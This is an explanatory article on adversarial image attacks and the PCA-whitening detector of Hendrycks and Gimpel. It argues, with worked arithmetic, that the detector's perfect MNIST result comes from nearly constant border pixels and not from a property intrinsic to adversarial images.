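# Dataset artefacts in adversarial images, and why a gap in principal components can mislead

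## Background: adversarial images, the MNIST digits and principal component analysis

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gives it a wrong label. A person looking at it still sees the original digit, dog or road sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, lists early attacks from 1988 and, against spam filters, from 2004. It dates the first effective method for neural networks to 2013, when two groups found it independently. Classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than images with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger than the deliberate change (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*).

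Classifiers proved hard to repair, so some researchers tried to detect adversarial images and reject them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built such a detector using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions along which data vary most. It separated adversarial from unaltered images of handwritten digits without error. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced this separation and traced it to pixels at the edge of the digit images that are almost always zero.

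A clean image (some papers write "natural") is an image from the dataset with no attack applied. The perturbation is the difference between an adversarial image and the clean image it was made from. A statistical gap between clean and adversarial images could come from the pictures in the dataset, from the attack that produced the perturbation, or from a property that adversarial images share. To tell these apart, we need to know how the pictures were made and how each attack changes a pixel.

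### The digits and the photographs

The digits come from MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, describe how they made it. They started from scans that NIST had collected from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, in which every pixel was either black or white. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, keeping its proportions, and the scaling algorithm smoothed the edges, which introduced grey pixels. They then placed each digit in a 28 by 28 pixel frame with its centre of mass in the middle. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers from 0 (empty background) to 255 (full ink).

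If the box always sat in the exact middle of the frame, it would leave four empty pixels on every side, and 384 of the 784 pixels would never contain ink. But the digits are centred by mass, so the box can sit off-centre. A 7, for example, has most of its ink near the top, so centring moves it down and its foot can reach into the margin. Some margin pixels therefore contain ink in some images, while those in the far corners almost never do. A pixel with the same value in all or nearly all training images is called a constant pixel.

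Carlini and Wagner (2017) say the box around each digit is 24 by 24 pixels. It is almost certainly 20 by 20, the size given on the dataset's own page and in the original 1994 description, which Yadav and Bottou reprint in *Cold Case* (2019). The error doesn't weaken Carlini and Wagner's argument, which needs only an empty margin of some width, because the smaller box leaves a wider margin.

Yadav and Bottou set out to recreate MNIST from the original 128 by 128 scans, because nobody had kept a full record of the processing. They found that a rounding error in the last processing step puts the average digit's centre of mass half a pixel away from the centre of the frame. The resampling code also left faint repeating patterns inside thick strokes, which they traced to a stray factor of 0.99. Both are dataset artefacts, regularities that come from collecting or processing the data and have no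 bearing on the question studied. Even the half-pixel shift can affect results, since a classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test images.

Three datasets of photographs provide a comparison. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet is a recognition task with larger images and 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Tiny-ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet with smaller images.

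### The size of a perturbation

Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and then measure a perturbation with one of a few standard distances, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L-infinity distance is the largest change at any single pixel, however many pixels change.

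L2 and L-infinity can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Turning one MNIST pixel from empty to full ink has a size of 1 under both. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of 0.1, but an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An attacker with an L-infinity limit can change every pixel by up to that limit, whereas each additional pixel changed increases the L2 size. Neither distance perfectly measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is better.

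### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest attack and the oldest of those described here. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. During training, a network adjusts itself to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker leaves the network alone and changes the picture to make the loss larger. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written g, has one entry per pixel, and each entry measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. The attack throws away everything in the gradient except its signs:

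x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here x is the clean image and ε is the attacker's chosen step size. The sign function gives +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε, however small that gradient is. A pixel stays unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero.

It is easiest to see why such a crude step works with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the total by ε × m × n, because the changes to the pixels all push it the same way. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the total moves by about 3.9, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It made errors on 1.6% of clean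 images, and on 99% after an attack with ε = 0.25. A neural network in the same paper misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits at that step size. A quarter of the brightness range is not a subtle change, but they defend it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits.

In practice, attackers also clip the result so that every pixel stays within the legal range. A background pixel in MNIST is already at 0, the bottom of the range, so it can go up by ε but not down.

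Iterative gradient attacks replace the single step with many small ones and recompute the gradient after each. In the version of Kurakin and colleagues, each step changes a pixel by one grey level out of 255, and the attacker then clips the picture so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. They take 20 steps for ε = 16. In their comparison on ImageNet, the iterative attacks made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often than the one-step attack. The one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but increasing ε had almost no further effect until it reached 32, when the noise was starting to obscure the picture.

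Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step and then projects back into the set of allowed perturbations. They start it from random points inside that set. The random start also shifts every pixel a little before the first gradient step, including pixels whose gradient is zero.

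The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack turns the problem around. A fast gradient sign attacker fixes a budget and does as much damage as possible within it, while this attacker fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that brings it about. Carlini and Wagner pick a wrong label t in advance (which makes the attack "targeted"; an untargeted one accepts any wrong label) and then minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

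where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ its L2 size. The function f compares the network's raw score for label t with its highest score for any other label. It is positive while some other label is ahead and drops to zero once t has caught up, so there is no reward for going further. An optional setting, κ, demands a lead of a chosen size, which gives adversarial images that the network misclassifies with more confidence. The constant c weighs a small change against a successful one. If c is too small the label never flips, and if it is too large the attack changes more than it has to, so Carlini and Wagner search for a suitable value by repeated halving. At the end they round each pixel to one of the 256 legal grey levels. For cruder attacks the rounding rarely matters. Here the changes are so small that it can undo them, and a further search then repairs the damage.

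Because the penalty on a change grows with its square, the optimal solution changes each pixel roughly in proportion to its influence on the scores. A pixel with little influence changes only slightly, whereas the fast gradient sign method would change it by the full ε. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner report a mean L2 size of 2.05 for this attack on an undefended MNIST classifier. A fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.25 that moved all 784 pixels would have an L2 size of 7. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Carlini-Wagner attacks as generally more powerful than the fast gradient sign method, but as needing more computing time.

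### Detectors and how to score them

A detector computes a score for each image and flags the image as adversarial when the score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe its performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither rate alone shows how good the detector is.

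One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 uses the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier to detect adversarial images. The best version they could train flagged 81% of adversarial images and 28% of clean ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, a batch of 1,000 images would produce about 280 false alarms, and the detector might still miss the one adversarial image.

To avoid choosing a threshold, Hendrycks and Gimpel report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three clean images score 1, 2 and 4, and three adversarial images score 3, 5 and 6. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all but the pair of 3 and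 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Random guessing gives 50%. At 100%, every adversarial image in the sample scores higher than every clean one, so some threshold separates them completely. The AUROC does not reflect how rare attacks are. Hendrycks and Gimpel mention this weakness and add a second measure, based on the share of flagged images that are adversarial.

Any such figure applies only to a particular combination of detector, dataset and attack. The CIFAR-10 detector just described had caught 99% of adversarial images from simpler attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. Its performance collapsed when Carlini and Wagner switched to their own attack, even though they had not yet tried to evade it.

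Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier, because the attacker ignores the detector or doesn't know it exists. Carlini and Wagner call this attacker a "zero-knowledge adversary". A detector-aware attack must fool the classifier and also pass the detector. In the strongest version, which they call "perfect-knowledge", the attacker knows the detector's parameters and adds a term to the loss that penalises a high detector score, so that the same gradient search works against both. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker who knows the detector's type and training method but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker can train a copy, attack it, and hope that the resulting images also pass the original.

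Carlini and Wagner regard the detector-unaware test as the bare minimum, which seems right. A detector that fails it is close to useless, and one that passes has only been shown to catch attacks that make no effort to evade it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise want evaluations to use strong attacks adapted to the defence, because many published defences failed when tested against stronger attacks.

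### Principal component analysis and whitening

PCA starts with the training images, each a list of n pixel values. It subtracts the average image from every image, so that each pixel has mean zero, and then computes the covariance matrix C, an n by n table. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each pixel, which is the average of its squared values. Every other entry is the covariance of two pixels, which is the average product of their values. It is large and positive when the two pixels tend to brighten together.

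Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives a recipe for what comes next. Find the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. Among all directions perpendicular to it, find the one with the most remaining variance, and carry on until there are n directions. These are the principal components. For MNIST there are 784 of them, and each is itself a pattern of 784 pixel weights. Linear algebra delivers them all at once by factoring the covariance matrix:

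C = U S Uᵀ

The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are the components, each of length 1. S is a table with zeros off its diagonal, and its diagonal entries λ₁, λ₂, … run from largest to smallest. Each λⱼ is the variance of the data along uⱼ, as *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) explains. If x is an image with the average image already subtracted, the amount of component j in x is the coefficient uⱼᵀx, found by multiplying uⱼ and x entry by entry and adding the products.

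Suppose the training set consists of four two-pixel images with values (111, 109), (109, 111), (91, 89) and (89, 91). Subtracting their average, (100, 100), leaves (11, 9), (9, 11), (−9, −11) and (−11, −9). Each pixel has variance 101 and the covariance between them is 99, so the two nearly always brighten and darken together. The component u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 describes this shared brightness and has variance 200, while u₂ = (1, −1)/√2 describes the difference between the pixels and has variance 2. The first image, which is (11, 9) after subtracting the average, has coefficients 20/√2 ≈ 14.1 along u₁ and 2/√2 ≈ 1.4 along u₂.

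Whitening divides each coefficient by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. The whitened image is S^(−1/2)Uᵀx, and its entry number j is uⱼᵀx/√λⱼ. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) explains that whitening is ordinarily used to give every coefficient variance 1, so that no feature dominates merely because of its scale. In the example the standard deviations are 14.1 and 1.4, so the image (11, 9) becomes (1, 1). The other three training images become (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the long thin cloud of points becomes a square.

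Two perturbations of the image (11, 9) can have the same L2 size but very different effects on its whitened coefficients. Adding 4 to both pixels gives (15, 13), which raises the coefficient on u₁ from 1 to 1.4 and leaves the one on u₂ unchanged. Adding 4 to the first pixel and subtracting 4 from the second gives (15, 5), which raises the coefficient on u₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves the one on u₁ unchanged. The second change is much easier to notice in the whitened coefficients because the training images vary little along u₂.

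Components late in the ranking, like u₂ here, have low variance. Their name varies between papers: Hendrycks and Gimpel call them "lower-ranked" components, while Carlini and Wagner call them "larger" ones, meaning larger in number. The sign of a component is arbitrary, as *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) notes, so (−1, 1)/√2 would have served as well as (1, −1)/√2. Only the size of a coefficient is therefore meaningful, not its sign. The same paper covers a variant called ZCA whitening, which rotates the whitened coefficients back into pixel coordinates so that the result can be viewed as an image.

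PCA ranks components only by how much the training images vary along them, without using the labels. Shlens lists among PCA's assumptions that directions of large variance hold the interesting structure. This is reasonable for many datasets, but a low rank does not show that a classifier ignores a component or that an attacker will favour it.

Because every step is linear, an attack that adds a perturbation δ to an image shifts its whitened coefficient j by uⱼᵀδ/√λⱼ. In the two-pixel example, the divisor for u₂ was about 1.4, on a scale of 255 grey levels. If √λⱼ is far smaller than that, a change of a single grey level can produce a very large coefficient, and if the variance λⱼ is exactly zero, the coefficient is undefined.

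## Direct comparison: the 2016 detector and the gap it found

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses this sensitivity by scoring an image on the size of its whitened low-variance coefficients. It performed best of the three detectors in their paper.

### How the detector scores an image

Hendrycks and Gimpel first compute the average image, the covariance matrix and the principal components from clean training images, separately for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 12,288 components.

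They then whiten the image they want to test. To avoid dividing by zero, their code notebook, *adversarial whitening*, adds a small constant to every variance, so coefficient j becomes

uⱼᵀx / √(λⱼ + 10⁻¹¹)

For most components, the variance λⱼ is far larger than 10⁻¹¹, so the constant makes no practical difference. It matters only for components along which the training images have almost no variance.

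The detector then discards the early coefficients. It drops the first 700 and keeps the last 84 on MNIST, drops 2,500 and keeps 572 on CIFAR-10, and drops 10,000 and keeps 2,288 on Tiny-ImageNet. The early components describe nearly everything a person would see in the picture. On Tiny-ImageNet, the first 5,000 account for 99.92% of the variance.

The score is the variance of the coefficients that remain. It measures spread among the coefficients of one image, whereas λⱼ measures spread among many images along one component. For example, if an image has only four late coefficients, 0.5, −1, 1 and −0.5, their mean is zero and their variance is 0.625. If an attack shifts them to 5.5, −7, −4 and 5.5, the mean is still zero but the variance rises to 31.4. Because whitened coefficients have variance 1 over the training images, a clean image should normally score around 1, or less if the added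 constant dominates some of the variances.

The detector flags an image whose score exceeds a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score depends only on what clean images look like, so computing it and the components requires no adversarial images. This is an advantage because several of the other detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined are neural networks trained on adversarial images, and such a network may learn patterns specific to the attacks in its training set.

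### The results

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector against the fast gradient sign method and an iterative gradient attack, both designed without regard to the detector. They tested each clean image alongside its own adversarial version. Both sets therefore show the same digits and objects, so subject matter cannot explain a gap between them.

The table gives the AUROC for each combination, followed by the paper's second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The AUPR is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing would score 50% on the AUPR too, because the two sets are the same size.

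| Dataset | Coefficients scored | Fast gradient sign (AUROC / AUPR) | Iterative attack (AUROC / AUPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | last 84 of 784 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | last 572 of 3,072 | 100% / 100% | 92.8% / 91.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | last 2,288 of 12,288 | 100% / 100% | 92.4% / 93.5% |

The detector perfectly separates fast gradient sign images from clean ones on all three datasets, and by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, every such image scored more than ten standard deviations above the clean mean. The iterative attack makes finer changes and leaves a weaker signal in photographs, but on MNIST it is no harder to detect than the fast gradient sign attack.

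The two AUROC figures for the iterative attack on photographs are imprecise because they probably come from small samples. The notebook prints the Tiny-ImageNet value as 0.92378328742. AUROC is the fraction of clean-adversarial pairs that the detector ranks correctly, and this value matches 1006/33² to the last digit, so the test probably used 33 clean images and 33 adversarial ones. The CIFAR-10 value of 0.92765 likewise suggests 200 of each. With 33 images of each kind, the standard error is roughly three and a half percentage points. The true value for Tiny-ImageNet could easily be 88% or 97%, and the difference between 92.4% and 92.8% is much smaller than the standard error.

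An AUROC of about 93% also leaves open how useful the detector would be in practice. Suppose 93% of adversarial images score higher than every clean image, and the other 7% score lower than every clean image. The AUROC is 93%, and the detector can catch 93% of attacks without any false alarms. The AUROC is also 93% if 7% of clean images score higher than every adversarial image and the rest score lower than all of them, but then a detector that may flag only 1% of clean images catches no attacks. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. An AUROC of 100% doesn't have this ambiguity, because every adversarial image scores higher than every clean one.

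### Ten billion standard deviations

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how much the gap between clean and adversarial scores varied among the perfect results. On CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean score of 1.46 with a standard deviation of 2.05, while fast gradient sign images had a mean of 72.2, about 34 standard deviations higher. On MNIST, every fast gradient sign image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean mean.

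If adult heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, a person 10 billion standard deviations taller than average would be 700,000 kilometres tall, nearly twice the distance to the Moon. The adversarial digits are far less strange than that, since people can still read them and no pixel has changed by more than the attacker's step size.

The attack therefore can't have produced a factor this large by itself, and most of it must come from the division. If the training images do not vary at all along a component, the divisor for that component is √10⁻¹¹, or about 0.000003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attack gives the image a coefficient of 0.1 along that component, the whitened coefficient is about 32,000, and its square is a billion. A clean image whose coefficient is zero still has a coefficient of zero after whitening.

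The size of the gap therefore depends partly on a constant that Hendrycks and Gimpel chose to keep the arithmetic stable. With 10⁻¹³ in place of 10⁻¹¹, the same squared coefficient would be 100 billion. With 10⁻⁴, the value they use when they display whitened images as pictures, it would be 100. The figure of 10 billion is thus a poor measure of how abnormal adversarial digits are. It is much better evidence that clean MNIST images have almost no variation along some of the last 84 components. Why they vary so little needs its own explanation. The low variation is also a reason to treat the perfect MNIST scores separately from the perfect scores on photographs, although the AUROC is the same.

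### How Hendrycks and Gimpel read the gap

Hendrycks and Gimpel interpreted the results as showing that adversarial images place abnormal emphasis on low-variance components. There is a good case for this reading. The score is simple, it does not come from training on attacks, and adversarial images scored higher than clean ones under both attacks on all three datasets. A result found only on MNIST, or only with the fast gradient sign method, would have been much easier to dismiss.

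They also saw a practical use for it. An attacker who wants to get past the detector has to make the image less abnormal, which might make the attack harder or cause it to fail. But they warned that an attacker can game any narrow metric, and the variance of a few late coefficients is a narrow metric. They tried to evade the detector themselves and proposed that defenders combine several different defences.

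Their preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests what another layer of defence might add. They squared the pixel values, blurred the image slightly and took the square root. The processed image often no longer fooled the classifier, and a defender could treat the change of label as a sign of an attack. An attacker who anticipated the processing could still succeed, but needed a perturbation 35% larger on average in L2 norm. That is a modest increase, and the experiment does not show whether the increases from several defences would add up.

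### The reproduction on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison in 2017 with a different attack and a different summary of the coefficients. They trained an MNIST classifier and measured how much the images use each component. For component j, their score is

S(j) = (1/N) · Σᵢ |PCA(Xᵢ)ⱼ|

Here N is the number of images, Xᵢ is image number i, and PCA(Xᵢ)ⱼ is its coefficient along component j. S(j) is the mean absolute coefficient along component j. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative coefficients from cancelling. If three images have coefficients of 2, −1 and −3 along a component, S(j) is 2, while the plain average is about −0.7.

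Carlini and Wagner computed the scores S(1) to S(784) on the training images. For each test image, they then used their own L2 attack to find the nearest adversarial image and computed the same scores on it. Clean and adversarial images showed no difference on the early components but differed substantially on the late ones. Carlini and Wagner agreed that the detector works on MNIST when the attacker makes no attempt to evade it, and wrote "It works!" in the slides for a talk about the paper.

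This makes the original result much more secure. Carlini and Wagner had set out to break detectors, and their attack looks for the smallest change that will produce the wrong label. If the trace came only from the full-size steps of the fast gradient sign method, it should have disappeared under their attack. S(j) is also defined without dividing by a standard deviation, so the gap does not depend on the constant of 10⁻¹¹.

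However, the two studies measure slightly different things. Hendrycks and Gimpel combine many components into one score per image to show whether individual images can be told apart, whereas S(j) averages each component over many images to show where in the ranking the gap lies. A few extreme images could raise that average while the rest look normal, so it can mislead about individual images. Because the clean scores come from training images and the adversarial scores from altered test images, part of the gap could in principle be a difference between the training and test sets. The matched pairs in the earlier study make this an unlikely explanation for most of the gap.

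### Why the comparison leaves the cause open

An attack can produce the pattern that Carlini and Wagner found, with no gap early in the ranking and a large one late, without favouring late components. The average L2 size of their attack's perturbations is 2.05. If a perturbation of that size were spread evenly over all 784 components, each coefficient would change by 2.05/√784, or about 0.07. This change would be unnoticeable in the first components, where clean coefficients are far larger, but would account for nearly the whole value in the last ones, where clean coefficients are almost zero.

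"Emphasis" can therefore mean that adversarial digits have larger late coefficients than clean digits, which they clearly do, or that attacks concentrate their changes in the late components. A stronger claim is that attacks need those changes to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner state the hypothesis in this strongest form in their slides, as the idea that adversarial images rely on later components. Neither S(j) nor the AUROC can test reliance, because both measure only what is present in the finished image. A test would have to prevent the attack from using the late components and check whether it still succeeds.

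The adversarial images differ from the clean ones both because they fool a classifier and because a gradient-based program has altered them. A gap between the two sets could therefore reflect something that all adversarial images share, an artefact of the attack, or an oddity of MNIST that makes almost any alteration stand out. Using more images would make the measurement of the gap more precise, but would not show which explanation is correct. Even the second attack helps only in part, because it also uses gradients and nothing in its objective discourages changes along late components.

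Carlini and Wagner advise finding the cause of a large abnormality before trusting a detector that depends on it. On MNIST, they found the cause in the border pixels.

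## Why nearly constant pixels dominate the last components

In MNIST, the top two rows of pixels are blank in 99.9% of images, according to Carlini and Wagner. The same is true of the two leftmost and two rightmost columns, and the bottom row is blank in 99% of images. The last principal components concentrate on these border pixels. Existing attacks often give the pixels non-zero values, which produces large coefficients on components where the coefficients of clean digits are close to zero.

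Carlini and Wagner support this diagnosis by separating the last 74 of the 784 components from the first 710. The last 74 (9.4%) explain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, and even that is rounding error. On the first 710 alone, the difference between clean and adversarial digits is much less dramatic, and it is slight on components 700 to 710. The MNIST score of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the last 84 components, so 74 of its 84 coefficients correspond to directions in which the training digits do not vary.

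### From constant pixels to last components

The covariance matrix C shows why constant pixels end up at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose pixel k is zero in every training image. Its average is zero, so it is still zero after PCA subtracts the average image, and its product with any other pixel is zero too. Row k and column k of C therefore contain nothing but zeros. Let eₖ be the direction that changes pixel k and no other, a list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying C by eₖ picks out column k, so

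C eₖ = 0 · eₖ

A principal component is a direction that the covariance matrix C only rescales, and the scaling factor is the variance along that direction. If pixel k is constant, C scales its direction eₖ by zero, so eₖ is a principal component with zero variance. No component can rank lower, because variance cannot be negative.

If several pixels are constant, they all have zero variance and tie for last place. The software may then return any set of perpendicular directions that spans them, so one component can mix several corner pixels. The squared coefficients along these components still add up to the sum of the squared values of those pixels.

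The code output of *MNIST-Digit-Classification*, a project on GitHub, shows that 717 of the 784 pixels vary across the 60,000 training images, so 67 are constant. The number of constant pixels falls as images are added, because an unusually drawn digit eventually covers a pixel that was blank in all the others. *Kaggle Digit Recognizer*, a blog post, reports 109 constant pixels in a sample of 1,000 images and 76 in a set of 42,000. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports 65 in all 70,000 training and test images.

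Constant pixels account for about 67 of Carlini and Wagner's 74 components. The other seven can't be pixels with very little ink, because even those vary too much. A pixel with a value of 1 out of 255 in one of 60,000 images, and zero in the rest, has a variance of (1/255)²/60,000, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total variance of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 is at most 196, so this pixel would account for at least 10⁻¹² of it, 18 orders of magnitude more than 10⁻³⁰.

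One possible explanation is that Carlini and Wagner ran PCA on fewer than 60,000 images. Researchers commonly hold back 5,000 for validation, and a smaller set has more constant pixels.

A combination of pixels can also be constant even when each pixel varies. UNSW's *Unsupervised Learning*, a set of university course notes, lists the standard deviation of individual pixels over 36,000 training images. Two neighbouring pixels in the top row have standard deviations of 0.00240 and 0.00525. We would get these values if each pixel contained ink in exactly one image, with a grey level of 116 in the first pixel and 254 in the second. If it is the same image, which seems likely for neighbours, then 254 times the first pixel minus 116 times the second is zero in every image. The two pixels then add one component with a tiny variance and one with a variance of exactly zero. A handful of such pairs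 would be enough to account for the difference between 67 and 74.

### What whitening does to a step of ten grey levels

A perturbation that moves an image a distance d along component j shifts its whitened coefficient by d/√λⱼ, whatever the coefficient was before.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a step of 10/255, or about 0.039, for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST. For simplicity, we can treat each pixel as a separate component. A pixel near the centre of the frame might have a variance of 0.1, and so a standard deviation of about 0.32. The step would then change its whitened coefficient by 0.039/0.32, or about 0.12, which is too small to detect.

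A border pixel that equals 0.1 in one training image out of 60,000 and 0 in all the others has a variance of 0.1²/60,000, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and a standard deviation of 0.00041. When the attack changes both pixels by ten grey levels, the border pixel's whitened coefficient moves by about 96, nearly 800 times as much as the other pixel's.

The simplification is crude for the central pixel because neighbouring pixels in a stroke brighten together, so PCA spreads them over many components. It is more realistic for an isolated border pixel, and MNIST contains pixels much like the one in the example. In the UNSW notes, one pixel in the second row has a standard deviation of 0.000165, which matches a pixel that has 8 grey levels of ink in one image and is blank in the rest of the 36,000. Changing this pixel by ten grey levels would move its whitened coefficient by 237.

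Clean images can produce large coefficients too. In the example, the one training image with ink in the border pixel has a whitened coefficient of 0.1/0.00041, or 245, more than twice the shift that the attack causes. Any pixel with ink in only one of 60,000 images has a whitened coefficient of √60,000 = 245 in that image, whatever the amount of ink. The whitened pixel has variance 1 over the training set, but 59,999 of its values are very close to zero and one is 245. Its standard deviation is therefore a poor guide to how far a typical clean image lies from the mean.

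Nearly constant pixels are also far more common than strictly constant ones. The border that Carlini and Wagner describe (two rows at the top, one at the bottom and two columns on each side) contains 184 pixels. The code in *MNIST-Digit-Classification* also applies a stricter filter, which keeps only pixels whose standard deviation exceeds ten grey levels, and 262 of the 784 pixels fail it. For these pixels, about a third of the image, a change of ten grey levels is at least as large as the standard deviation.

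### When the variance is exactly zero

If λⱼ is zero, d/√λⱼ is undefined. People who work with MNIST regularly run into this problem. In the UNSW notes, R's PCA function stops with the message "cannot rescale a constant/zero column to unit variance". *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) drops the zero-variance pixels before computing correlations, which are undefined for them. It also leaves the remaining pixels unscaled, on the grounds that scaling them to unit variance would artificially amplify background noise. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025), methods that invert the covariance matrix cannot be used directly because the edge pixels are uniform.

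A common remedy is to add a small constant to the variances, like the 10⁻¹¹ in *adversarial whitening*. *Fast Swap-Based Element Selection for Multiplication-Free Dimension Reduction* (2026) adds 10⁻⁵ times the largest variance. Without a constant, the program divides by rounding error where the variance should be zero.

The table shows the whitened coefficient that a step of 10/255 produces along a constant direction under each choice. The first and third rows use a total variance of about 53 and a largest component variance of about 5, which are rough values for MNIST with pixels between 0 and 1.

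| In place of the zero variance | Whitened coefficient after the step |
|---|---|
| Rounding error, at 10⁻³⁰ of the total variance | about 5 trillion |
| 10⁻¹¹ (Hendrycks and Gimpel's score) | 12,400 |
| 10⁻⁵ times the largest variance | about 5.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ (their setting for displaying images) | 3.9 |

Under all four choices, a clean image has a coefficient of zero along a constant direction, and an image with a changed pixel has a nonzero coefficient. This is why the MNIST detector can reach an AUROC of 100% even though the scale of its scores is arbitrary.

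We can now explain the gap of 10 billion standard deviations. If the fast gradient sign method raises all 67 constant pixels by 10/255, each contributes a squared coefficient of about 150 million. Divided over the score's 84 coefficients, these pixels add at most about 120 million. For that to be 10 billion standard deviations above the clean mean, the standard deviation of the clean scores must be about 0.01 or less. That is plausible, because a clean digit normally has a coefficient of almost exactly zero along nearly all 84 components.

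One unusual digit in the clean sample would also have changed the figure greatly, even with exactly the same adversarial images. A single coefficient of 245 gives an image a score of about 700. One such image among 200 would raise the standard deviation of the clean scores to about 50 and shrink the gap from 10 billion standard deviations to a few million.

### The same detector without PCA

If most of the score comes from constant pixels, a much simpler rule should work nearly as well: flag any new image with a nonzero value at a pixel that is zero in every training image. This rule needs no covariance matrix, whitening or threshold tuning. Neither Hendrycks and Gimpel nor Carlini and Wagner report testing it, so this prediction rests on the algebra. The squared coefficients along the constant directions have the same sum as the squared values of the constant pixels, and the detector divides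 this sum by 10⁻¹¹ before averaging it with a few much smaller terms.

The simple rule would raise a few false alarms on clean digits. The count of constant pixels drops from 67 in the training images to 65 when the test images are included, so at least one clean test image must have ink in a pixel that is zero throughout the training set. Both the rule and the PCA detector would flag that image.

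Harmless damage should also set off both detectors. Suppose a speck of dust on the scanner brightens one constant pixel by a single grey level. No person would see the difference, and a classifier would almost certainly give the same label. By calculation rather than experiment, the whitened coefficient would be about 1,240 and the image's score about 18,000, compared with clean scores whose standard deviation is around 0.01.

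The perfect MNIST result therefore shows only that Hendrycks and Gimpel's attacks change pixels that are empty in clean digits, whether or not these changes help to fool the classifier. This is a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. Carlini and Wagner likewise conclude that the difference is real but "not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples".

### Late components amplify any noise

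Photographs have few if any constant pixels, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector also perfectly separated fast gradient sign images from clean photographs. A milder form of the same effect could explain this result, because whitening magnifies a perturbation along any component with low variance.

Take noise that does not depend on the image, and let νⱼ be its variance along component j. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the images along that component rises from λⱼ to λⱼ + νⱼ, a relative rise of

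νⱼ/λⱼ

If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel with variance σ², it adds the same variance, νⱼ = σ², to every component, because each component has length 1. The relative rise is therefore largest where λⱼ is smallest. In the two-pixel example from the background section, the components had variances of 200 and 2. Noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels adds 4 to each, which raises the first variance by 2% and triples the second.

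This can account for scores of the size seen on CIFAR-10, where the fast gradient sign method raised the mean by about 71. If the perturbation behaves like noise spread evenly over the components, with a variance of (10/255)² per pixel, the late components would need a typical standard deviation of about 1.2 grey levels to produce that rise. This is plausible for the faintest patterns in small photographs. A step of ten grey levels is then large compared with the normal variation, but far less extreme than on a constant MNIST pixel.

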